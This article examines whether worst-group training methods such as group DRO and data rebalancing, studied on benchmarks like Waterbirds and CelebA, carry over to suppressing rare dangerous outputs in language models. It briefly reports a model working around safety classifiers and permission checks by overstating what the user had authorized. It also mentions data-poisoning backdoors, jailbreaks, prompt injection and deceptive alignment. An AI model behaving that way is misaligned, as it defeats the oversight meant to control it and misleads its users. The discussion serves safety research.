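# Whether worst-group training results transfer to suppressing rare dangerous behaviors in language models

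## Average loss, worst-group loss and rare dangerous outputs

Worst-group training teaches a machine-learning model to do well on the part of its data where it does worst, instead of only on average. Researchers developed it for classifiers that scored well overall but failed on a small, recognizable group of cases, such as a bird classifier that handled gulls over the sea but made mistakes on gulls over a field. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have a problem that looks similar. They behave acceptably nearly all the time but occasionally produce something dangerous, such as usable instructions for a weapon or an action that gets around a safeguard. Developers can borrow the methods if the two problems are alike, but if they differ in an important way, the same methods may yield good test scores without making the model much safer outside the test.

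Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the company's internal use caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model outputs), and in every case the model was trying to finish the user's task. But *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that deployed models process billions of queries a day, while a typical evaluation set holds hundreds or thousands. A failure rate of 0.01% over a billion queries would mean 100,000 failures.

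### How a training objective counts errors

A training example consists of an input $x$ and a desired output $y$. The loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ is a number that grows as a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ does worse on that example. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired output, so that a loss of 0.1 means a probability of about 90% and a loss of 5 means less than 1%. Average-loss training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the parameters with the lowest mean loss over all $n$ examples:

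$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Every example counts once, so a type of example that makes up a thousandth of the data carries a thousandth of the weight.

To depart from this, somebody has to divide up the data. A group is a subset of the data that the researchers define in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by combining photographs of birds with separate photographs of backgrounds. Two classes (waterbird, landbird) and two backgrounds (water, land) make four groups, and of the 4,795 training images only 56 show a waterbird on land. The worst-group loss is the mean loss of whichever group fares worst, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$:

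$$L_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Worst-group accuracy is the corresponding measure for right and wrong answers: the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

Minimizing the worst-group loss is a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model against the worst reweighting of the data within an allowed set. Group DRO allows any mixture of the given groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest group loss, and training only needs to minimize that maximum. Sagawa and colleagues warn that very general sets of reweightings can produce overly pessimistic models, trained for test conditions that will never arise. Other objectives need no groups, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result over a set fraction of cases with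 the worst results, such as the worst 5%.

Take a training set of 10,000 examples. On 9,990 ordinary ones the loss is 0.1, and on 10 dangerous ones it is 5. The average is

$$\frac{9{,}990 \times 0.1 + 10 \times 5}{10{,}000} = 0.1049,$$

or about 0.105. Halving the loss on the dangerous examples, which would be a big improvement where it counts, lowers the average by 0.0025. Trimming the loss on the ordinary examples from 0.1 to 0.0975 lowers it by the same amount. Average-loss training gives equal credit for both, although the second change leaves the model exactly as dangerous as before. The worst-group loss tells them apart. It stays at 5 whatever happens to the ordinary examples, even if their loss drops to zero, and it moves only when the dangerous examples improve.

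Upweighting is the simplest remedy. It makes chosen examples count for more, through a larger loss weight $w_i$ or through more frequent sampling, and then minimizes

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Weighting each dangerous example by 999 and each ordinary one by 1 gives the two groups equal total weight. The weighted average loss is then 2.55, and halving the loss on dangerous examples lowers it to 1.3. Someone has to choose these weights before training, whereas group DRO shifts weight toward high-loss groups during training.

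This arithmetic compares one improvement with another, but a large enough model may be able to make all of them. These losses are never negative, so a group that makes up a share $p$ of the data has a mean loss of at most the overall average divided by $p$. If training pushes the average in the example down to 0.00001, the ten dangerous examples cannot average more than 0.01. Sagawa and colleagues found that once a large neural network fits its training data almost perfectly, average-loss training has already made the worst-group training loss tiny, and the failures occur on new examples from the group. Changing the weights therefore acts directly on only the first of two possible causes of a rare failure: the objective gave it too little weight, or the model learned the training cases but nothing that extends beyond them.

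### Fine-tuning, human feedback and red-teaming

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on additional data to suit the model to a task or make it more useful in general. For safety, that data can include harmful requests together with refusals.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's judgments, often through a second model trained to predict them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main method for fine-tuning AI models, but also describes human approval as a flawed proxy for good behavior, since people make mistakes and have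 biases.

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes another average, the expected reward. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain that training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only if the model produces that output during training. Otherwise the probability falls indirectly, because other outputs have gained probability or because the model generalizes from similar ones. As the model improves, it samples fewer bad outputs, so direct corrections become rarer. If a bad output has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, a training run that draws a million answers has a 37% chance of never producing it. The ten dangerous examples in the calculation above had a small weight in the dataset, but here there may be no dangerous examples to weight.

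In red-teaming, people or programs supply the missing cases by searching for inputs that bring out harmful behavior. The prompts or scenarios they use are red-team data. Some are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that lead to a harmful output, as scored by a judge (a person or, more often, another model). Adversarial training teaches the model to behave well on the attacks that worked. A common side effect is over-refusal, where the model starts refusing harmless requests too.

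### Three kinds of rare failure

Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the behavior in question. If $p(x)$ is that probability for a prompt $x$, and prompts come from a distribution $D$, then the overall failure rate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,].$$

Very different models can have the same failure rate. One model might always fail on one prompt in a million and never on the others, while another might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each prompt. A thousand random test questions would probably reveal no failures in either model. But anyone who finds the first model's bad prompt can repeat the failure at will, while an attacker targeting the second model can only keep trying prompts until one fails.

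Jailbreakers exploit failures on unusual prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024) observe in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a model with good average behavior on its training distribution can still behave very badly on rare inputs, and that such inputs become much more common when an adversary chooses them. Some of these inputs are unusual only relative to the training data. Bengio and colleagues' list of known jailbreaks includes requests in Morse code, but also requests in Swahili, an ordinary language for millions of people. How rare a failure is therefore depends on the mix of prompts as much as on the model.

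Other failures come from plain prompts and random sampling. A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests had received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

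Numbers like these depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would, by itself, mark about 63% of requests as failing at least once. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B is somewhat reassuring, because a judge that erred this often on every model's answers would have raised that figure too.

An average can almost completely hide this kind of failure. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compares 5 samples per prompt with 150. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, while the number of prompts with at least one observed failure rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290.

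A backdoor is a harmful behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary testing can miss it if no tester includes that trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors by adding corrupted documents to the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every model size, about 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning experiments where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, success also depended far more on the number of corrupted examples than on their share of the data.

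This result complicates the lesson of the 10,000-example calculation, because it shows that a model can learn a behavior even when it contributes little to the average loss. The model learned the behavior through standard training, from a tiny fraction of the data and without upweighting. This was probably possible because the behavior was consistent and didn't conflict with anything else, so the model could learn it without doing worse on other text. Learning to refuse many kinds of dangerous requests while still answering similar harmless ones is presumably much harder than learning to respond to one fixed phrase.

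A trigger can also arise without an attacker. Wu and Hilton discuss deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model uses clues to tell whether it is in training and behaves well only there. Deployment would then be the trigger, so no training example would contain the failure.

### Five conditions that subgroup benchmarks meet

The more the results of worst-group training depend on their original setting, the less likely they are to transfer to rare dangerous outputs. Datasets like Waterbirds meet five conditions that dangerous outputs may not.

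1. The groups are known. Sagawa and colleagues assume that every training example comes with its group, and their main experiments use four or six groups. A general-purpose language model works in what Bengio and colleagues call an open-ended domain, where developers typically cannot anticipate every possible use, let alone every misuse.

2. Training contains examples of each group. The smallest group is 56 of 4,795 images in Waterbirds, 1,387 of 162,770 in the celebrity-photo dataset CelebA, and 1,521 of 206,175 sentence pairs in MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Each is around 1% of its dataset, more than 70 times the frequency in Anthropic's monitoring. Upweighting multiplies whatever is there, and a failure with no examples stays at zero under any weight.

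3. The test has the same groups. Their proportions may change in any way, but no fifth kind of bird picture turns up in Waterbirds. A new jailbreak may resemble nothing in the training data. Training on old attacks can still help if the model generalizes to new ones, but that is then a fact about generalization, which the worst-group objective does not secure.

4. Labels are cheap. The makers of Waterbirds chose each background themselves, so the group labels cost them nothing. Judging a language model's answer can take an expert. Bengio and colleagues give the example of whether to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin to an elderly patient with several conditions, a question that takes even an experienced doctor time. Sometimes the text alone cannot settle it: an account of weaknesses in a country's biological defenses may serve a health official or an attacker.

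5. Nobody searches for new failures. Birds do not go looking for backgrounds that fool the classifier. Attackers on language models do, and since developers need specific examples of a failure in order to train against it, Bengio and colleagues describe a "cat and mouse" game in which each side keeps responding to the other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that found over 60,000 exploits against 19 production AI systems and calls adversarial training "a standard but flawed defense". It also credits developers with having made their safeguards take significantly more effort to get past. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) has a similar mixture for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads: by developers' own figures for models released between April 2024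 and July 2025, success rates were falling but still relatively high.

The conditions can fail separately, and which ones fail depends on the kind of model failure. If a model answers one of a fixed list of harmful questions badly once in 10,000 samples, developers know the prompts and can collect examples of the failure by sampling long enough, so they mainly need computation and a reliable judge. Developers can't collect examples of a jailbreak that nobody has invented yet, and someone may be trying to invent it. With a backdoor, developers may know exactly which output they fear but not which input triggers it.

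## Group DRO and simpler reweighting on fixed-subgroup benchmarks

Most of the evidence for worst-group training comes from four classification datasets, including Waterbirds. Each has a spurious correlation, meaning that an attribute irrelevant to the right answer accompanies it in most of the training data. A classifier that relies on this attribute can score well on average, but it fails on the groups where the attribute predicts the wrong answer.

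### Four benchmarks with a shortcut

In Waterbirds, the shortcut is the background. Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of the training waterbirds against water and 95% of the training landbirds against land. They split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test images, to have enough examples of the rare combinations to measure performance on them.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) measured how strong the shortcuts are in the other three benchmarks in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. The CelebA task is to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond. The shortcut is gender, since 24% of the women in the training photographs are blond but only 2% of the men are. In MultiNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the pairs tended to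 use negation words in contradictions, so 76% of the pairs with "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" in the second sentence are contradictions.

CivilComments is the closest of the four to safety work on language models. The task is to recognize toxic comments from online forums. Comments that mention a demographic identity are toxic more often than the rest (16% against 8%), so a classifier may flag a harmless comment because it mentions Muslims or women. For testing, researchers combine eight identities with the two labels to get 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Group DRO isn't designed for overlapping groups, so they train it on four coarser groups, defined by the label and whether the comment mentions any identity.

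| Benchmark | What defines a group | Number of groups | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird type and background | 4 | Waterbirds on land: 56 of 4,795 (1.2%) |
| CelebA | Hair color and gender | 4 | Blond men: 1,387 of 162,770 (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | Relation between sentences and negation | 6 | Second sentence follows, with negation: 1,521 of 206,175 (0.7%) |
| CivilComments | Toxicity and mention of an identity | 4 in training, 16 in testing | Toxic, no identity: 12,731 of 269,038 (4.7%), for the four coarse groups |

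### How group DRO shifts the weights

Group DRO gives each of the $m$ groups a weight $q_g$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and training solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the mean loss on group $g$. This is the worst-group loss again, but writing it with weights lets training shift its attention gradually. An earlier algorithm jumped to whichever group was worst at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Theirs repeats four small steps:

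1. Pick a group $g$ at random and draw one of its examples.
2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on that example and raise the group's weight exponentially: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q \ell)$.
3. Divide every weight by the sum of the weights, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model to lower its loss on the example, in proportion to the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell$.

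The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ set how fast the weights and the model change, and $\nabla_\theta \ell$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Suppose four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each, $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and the model has a loss of 3 on waterbirds on land and 0.1 on every other group. One update on the hard group raises its weight to $0.25 \times e^{0.3} \approx 0.34$, or 0.31 after rescaling. Ten updates on each group at unchanged losses would give the hard group about 86% of the total weight. In practice, the model improves on the hard group during training, so its loss falls and its weight stops growing relative to the others.

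The procedure's running time is within 5% of ordinary training's for the same number of passes through the data. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, improved the algorithm and proved that, for convex losses (those with a single valley), no method can do better than an error that shrinks like $\sqrt{m/T}$ after $T$ steps, where $m$ is the number of groups and is large. Keeping the error fixed therefore takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of groups. This hardly matters with four groups of bird pictures, but it could matter to a developer who divides misuse into thousands of categories. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the result is only a guide for them.

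A researcher could try to replace group DRO's moving weights with fixed weights guessed at the start. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex losses, there is always some fixed set of weights for which the group DRO solution is among the models that minimize the weighted loss. For other losses, such weights may not exist. Their counterexample has two data points and a model with one parameter. A compromise setting of the parameter has a worst loss of 0.6, but minimizing the loss under any fixed weighting gives a setting that is good for one point and has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

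### Why group DRO needed regularization

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO by fine-tuning ResNet50, an image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, an early language model, on MultiNLI. They varied the regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, in two ways. The first was an $\ell_2$ penalty, which discourages large parameters by adding $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss. They raised $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The second was early stopping, in which the image networks made one pass through the data instead of 300 on Waterbirds or 50 on CelebA. Each table cell gives the accuracy in percent for average-loss training first and group DRO second.

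| Regularization | Benchmark | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 / 97.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 60.0 / 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 / 94.7 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 41.1 / 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 / 82.0 | 99.9 / 99.0 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 / 96.6 | 35.7 / 97.5 | 21.3 / 84.6 |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | CelebA | 95.8 / 93.5 | 40.4 / 93.4 | 37.8 / 86.7 |
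| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 / 93.2 | 7.1 / 74.2 | 6.7 / 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 / 91.8 | 14.2 / 85.1 | 25.0 / 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 / 81.4 | 78.6 / 83.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

With standard regularization, group DRO gave no improvement over ordinary training on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. This is because both methods already classified at least 99% of the worst group's training examples correctly, which left almost no training errors for reweighting to correct.

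A toy problem from Idrissi and colleagues shows how a model can get every training example right and still fail on new ones. They gave a linear classifier one reliable feature, one shortcut that it could learn much faster, and 1,200 features of pure noise. Trained to minimize average loss, the classifier used the shortcut for the common examples and memorized the rare ones by their noise. A new rare example has different noise, so memorization doesn't help and the classifier falls back on the shortcut.

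Strong regularization makes memorizing harder, so the model can no longer fit every training example. On Waterbirds, a strongly regularized model trained on average loss misclassified almost two thirds of the rare group's 56 training images, and worst-group test accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. Group DRO kept the rare group's training accuracy at 97.5%, and most of that accuracy carried over to new images. Strong regularization therefore helped the rare group here only when combined with the worst-group objective. Group DRO's average accuracy was at most about three points lower than that of average-loss training under the same regularization.

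Two results don't fit this account neatly. On Waterbirds, group DRO gained 17 points even with standard regularization, although both models classified every training image correctly. Perhaps the weights influenced which of the many perfect fits training produced. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped BERT but a stronger $\ell_2$ penalty didn't, so anyone adding regularization has to check which kind works.

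Some overfitting remained even in the good runs. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant they tuned. This raises the loss more for small groups, so training gives them more weight. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, although average accuracy dropped from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point.

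Group DRO can also help when the categories are only approximately right. In another experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with the attribute "wearing lipstick" and four distractors, such as smiling and having an oval face. Combined with hair color, these made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used the correct groups and 37.8% for average-loss training. A proxy closely correlated with gender was enough for most of the gain, but someone still had to know roughly what the shortcut was to choose it.

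### How far simpler methods get

Labelling every training example by group can be expensive. For CivilComments, somebody has to read each comment and note all the identities it mentions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, tried to manage without those labels. They first trained an ordinary classifier for a limited time and collected the set $E$ of training examples that it got wrong. Then they trained a second classifier with these examples upweighted by a factor $\lambda$:

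$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Just Train Twice assumes that a briefly trained classifier has learned the shortcut and little else, so its mistakes lie mainly in the rare groups. This assumption held up well on Waterbirds, where waterbirds on land were 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the mistakes, and the first classifier got 87.5% of them wrong. On MultiNLI, the worst group made up 1.0% of the training examples and only 2.2% of the mistakes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI and from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments. On average, these gains closed three quarters of the gap between average-loss training and group DRO.

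Training on conditional value at risk (CVaR) also concentrates on difficult examples without group labels, recalculating which ones are worst as training proceeds. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues it did much worse, with worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments. The examples with the highest loss at any moment included many from groups on which the model already did well, and the selection kept changing. On CelebA, even the best-performing selection size captured only 13% of the blond men. Liu and colleagues then made their own method more like CVaR by updating its list of mistakes during the second round of training. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% with an update every 50 passes through the data and 77.1% with an update every 10.

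Idrissi and colleagues tested whether any of these methods beats simply balancing the data. They balanced it either by sampling rare groups more often, so that each batch contains every group equally, or by discarding data until every group is as small as the smallest. Both approaches have a version that balances only the classes (blond and non-blond, say) and needs no group labels. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method and ran each one five times. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. Its last column shows how many points the average fell when they chose the settings by average accuracy, as a developer without group labels would have to.

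| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Loss without labels for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 19.7 |
| Sampling classes equally | No | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Cutting classes to equal size | No | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
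| Sampling groups equally | Yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 17.2 |
| Cutting groups to equal size | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 14.9 |

Cutting the groups to equal size leaves only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, but this method still did slightly better on Waterbirds than group DRO. Group DRO's lead in the average comes entirely from MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suspect this is because few MultiNLI sentences contain a negation word, so the shortcut is mild and full rebalancing loses more than it gains. Group DRO can adjust the balance between groups less drastically than full rebalancing does.

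Average-loss training, in the first row of the table, reached 79.7% on CelebA, where Liu and colleagues had reported 47.2% and Sagawa and colleagues 41.1%. The improvement most likely came from a broader search for good settings. With that much tuning, the advantage of Just Train Twice over average-loss training shrank to 0.6 points on average, all of it from CivilComments. Part of the gain that earlier comparisons credited to new objectives was therefore probably due to weak baselines.

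As the last column shows, every method depended on group labels in the validation set, a separate collection of examples. Just Train Twice needs no group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues used validation labels to choose its settings. Without those labels, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The labelled validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 images worked as well as the full set of about 1,200, but with half as many, accuracy dropped to 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 photographs were enough. On these benchmarks, a modest labelled sample of the rare failure, used only to choose between models, helped more than group labels on the entire training set.

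Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, explained why a small amount of data can improve worst-group accuracy so much. They trained a network to minimize average loss on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land. Its worst-group accuracy on normal test images was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%, about the same as for a network trained on balanced data. The first network had learned to recognize the birds well, but its final prediction relied too much on the background.

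Their remedy retrains only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction. This takes minutes on a single graphics processor, but it needs a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group, and therefore group labels for that set. In a later comparison in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025), last-layer retraining reached 90.2% on Waterbirds, close to group DRO's 90.6%, but only 80.7% on CelebA, where group DRO reached 89.3%. However, Jo and colleagues appear to have retrained on training images, and Kirichenko and colleagues had found that held-out images work considerably better.

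This remedy has a limit. Kirichenko and colleagues also made composite images with a handwritten digit, which served as the shortcut, above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the answer perfectly in training, they could not recover the car-or-truck distinction well from the network's features. They could when 1% of the training images were exceptions, which was enough for the network to learn the more difficult feature even though it made little use of it.

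In a master's thesis from December 2025, *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, Zhang (2025) found in experiments on all four benchmarks that balancing classes by upweighting or repeated sampling often makes worst-group accuracy collapse, while discarding data can remove rare examples that the model needs. A mixture of the two approaches gave more stable results. Zhang also attributes the success of last-layer retraining mainly to better group balance in the retraining data. If that is right, the choice of examples matters more than which part of the network is retrained.

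### Why the effect of weights fades

Importance weighting makes training examples count according to how common they will be later, and upweighting a rare group is one case of it. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained neural networks to classify images, using 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs and letting one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the weights had the expected effect. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of new images classified as dogs no longer clearly depended on the weights. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, similar to the 78% agreement among models that differed only in their random starting point.

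The explanation that Byrd and Lipton build on comes from earlier mathematical work on linear classifiers. Suppose the classifier already gets every example right. It can then lower its loss further just by scaling up its parameters, which makes it more confident everywhere. If $R$ is the size of the parameters and $m_i$ is the distance of example $i$ from the decision boundary, then for large $R$ the weighted loss on the example is roughly

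$$w_i\, e^{-R m_i} = e^{-(R m_i - \ln w_i)}.$$

A weight of 256 subtracts $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$ from the exponent once, while $R$ keeps growing. Eventually the examples closest to the boundary dominate the loss whatever their weights, and the classifier settles on the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on both sides, which depends only on where the examples are. For the same kind of linear model, *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that the weights affect how fast training converges, which fits their strong early effect.

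Discarding data differs from reweighting because it can remove the examples that determine the boundary. Idrissi and colleagues also saw this difference in deep networks. When they allowed only weak regularization, group DRO lost 10.3 points of worst-group accuracy and sampling groups equally lost 12, but cutting groups to equal size lost 1.5. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves, for one type of classifier, that balancing groups by discarding data lowers worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common. Roughly, a large group contains more extreme examples than a small one, and those examples determine the boundary.

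In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an $\ell_2$ penalty restored some of the effect of weights, but dropout did not. The penalty helps because it stops the parameters from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found it unsatisfying as a solution because the effect of a weight of 10 then depends on an unrelated setting, and nobody knows how to choose that setting to get the intended effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a student-style replication, reported consistent results.

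How much of this applies to language models depends on the stage of training. Sagawa and colleagues count generative models among those that cannot get close to zero training loss. A model that predicts ordinary text can never be certain of every next word, so weights should keep their influence. But a large model that makes several passes over a few thousand refusals may fit them nearly perfectly, in which case the weights would lose influence, as they did with the cat and dog classifier. Developers can check which case applies by looking at the training loss for each category of request.

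### When the rare group itself changes

All the results so far come from tests in which the rare group has the same distribution as in training. Group DRO protects against any mixture $\sum_g q_g P_g$ of the group distributions $P_g$, but it assumes each $P_g$ stays fixed. This assumption is most doubtful for small groups, because a few dozen examples can easily miss much of what a group contains.

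Jo and colleagues tested what happens when the rare group changes between training and testing. In Waterbirds, the only waterbirds on land in training were ducks and other waterfowl, and the test used seabirds. In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and all wore glasses in the test. In a dataset of colored handwritten digits, they rotated the rare group by 90 degrees for the test. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The Waterbirds figures use corrected labels, because three landbird species had been mislabeled as waterbirds.

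| Change in the rare group | Group DRO, no change | Group DRO, after change | Jo and colleagues' method, no change | Jo and colleagues' method, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated | 73.1 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 71.8 |
| Waterfowl to seabirds | 94.1 | 91.7 | 95.1 | 93.7 |
| No glasses to glasses | 89.3 | 59.8 | 90.4 | 72.1 |

Removing the few photographs of blond men with glasses from the training set lowered group DRO's score by almost 30 points, even though glasses have nothing to do with hair color. Last-layer retraining fell by about as much, from 80.7% to 50.3%. Group DRO's average accuracy hardly moved (92.6% before, 92.4% after), so the average alone would not have revealed the drop. After the removal, every man with glasses in the training set had hair of another color. This created a new shortcut, from glasses on a man to "not blond", which none of the four group labels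 captured. Blond men with glasses are scarce in CelebA, so the exact figures are probably based on few images, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to chance.

The method that Jo and colleagues propose lets each group distribution move a limited distance as well. They considered measuring that distance with a divergence such as KL, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. But a set of distributions defined in this way can only reweight examples that are already in the training data, and those include no blond men with glasses. They chose a distance that allows for new examples instead, and measured it between the network's internal features. This leads to the training problem

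$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_{g} q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Big[\max_{\lVert z' - z(x)\rVert \le \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell(\theta; z', y)\Big],$$

where $z(x)$ is the activation just before the last layer and $\epsilon$ is a constant. At each step, the algorithm shifts the activation a short way in the direction that raises the loss, and then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. Smaller groups get larger shifts: for the 56 waterbirds on land, the allowed distance is about eight times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land. This is a simple form of adversarial training on internal activations. It recovered 12 of the 30 points on CelebA, which is a real improvement, but it still left the model far below its accuracy on blond men without glasses.

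A harder version of the problem has test groups that never occur in training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, trained models to predict star ratings from review text, with each reviewer as a group, and tested them on new reviewers. Accuracy for the worst reviewer was lower with group DRO than with average-loss training on Amazon reviews (8.0% against 12.0%) and IMDB film reviews (10.8% against 15.0%), but higher on Yelp (27.0% against 18.0%). These numbers are unreliable. Each Amazon reviewer in the test had 75 reviews, so the difference there amounts to three reviews by what may have been one very unusual person. A steadier measure is accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, which is lower than for 90% of the others. On that measure, group DRO tied with average-loss training on Amazon and was behind by 0.9 points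 on IMDB and 3 on Yelp. These results suggest that training for the worst known reviewers did not reliably improve accuracy for new ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues did better on all three datasets by upweighting a range of reviewers for whom the model did poorly, with the largest weights for the worst.

### Lessons that safety training can test

These lessons come from classifiers, so each is worded here as a prediction about language models that an experiment could contradict.

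1. Worst-case weights help only while the model still makes errors in training. If a safety-tuned model already has almost no training loss on any category of harmful request, group DRO should add little unless developers also limit how closely the model fits the data.

2. Balanced sampling gets most of the gain. An elaborate weighting scheme should have only a small lead over equal sampling of the known categories, provided that both receive the same amount of tuning. A comparison with average-loss training alone cannot settle this.

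3. A small labelled test of the rare failure is worth more than labels throughout the training data. Choosing among finished models by their worst category should reduce failures noticeably, even with no change to the training objective.

4. Few examples are enough if the model already represents the relevant distinction. A few hundred well-chosen cases should fix failures on requests that the model can already recognize as harmful, and should do much less where it cannot.

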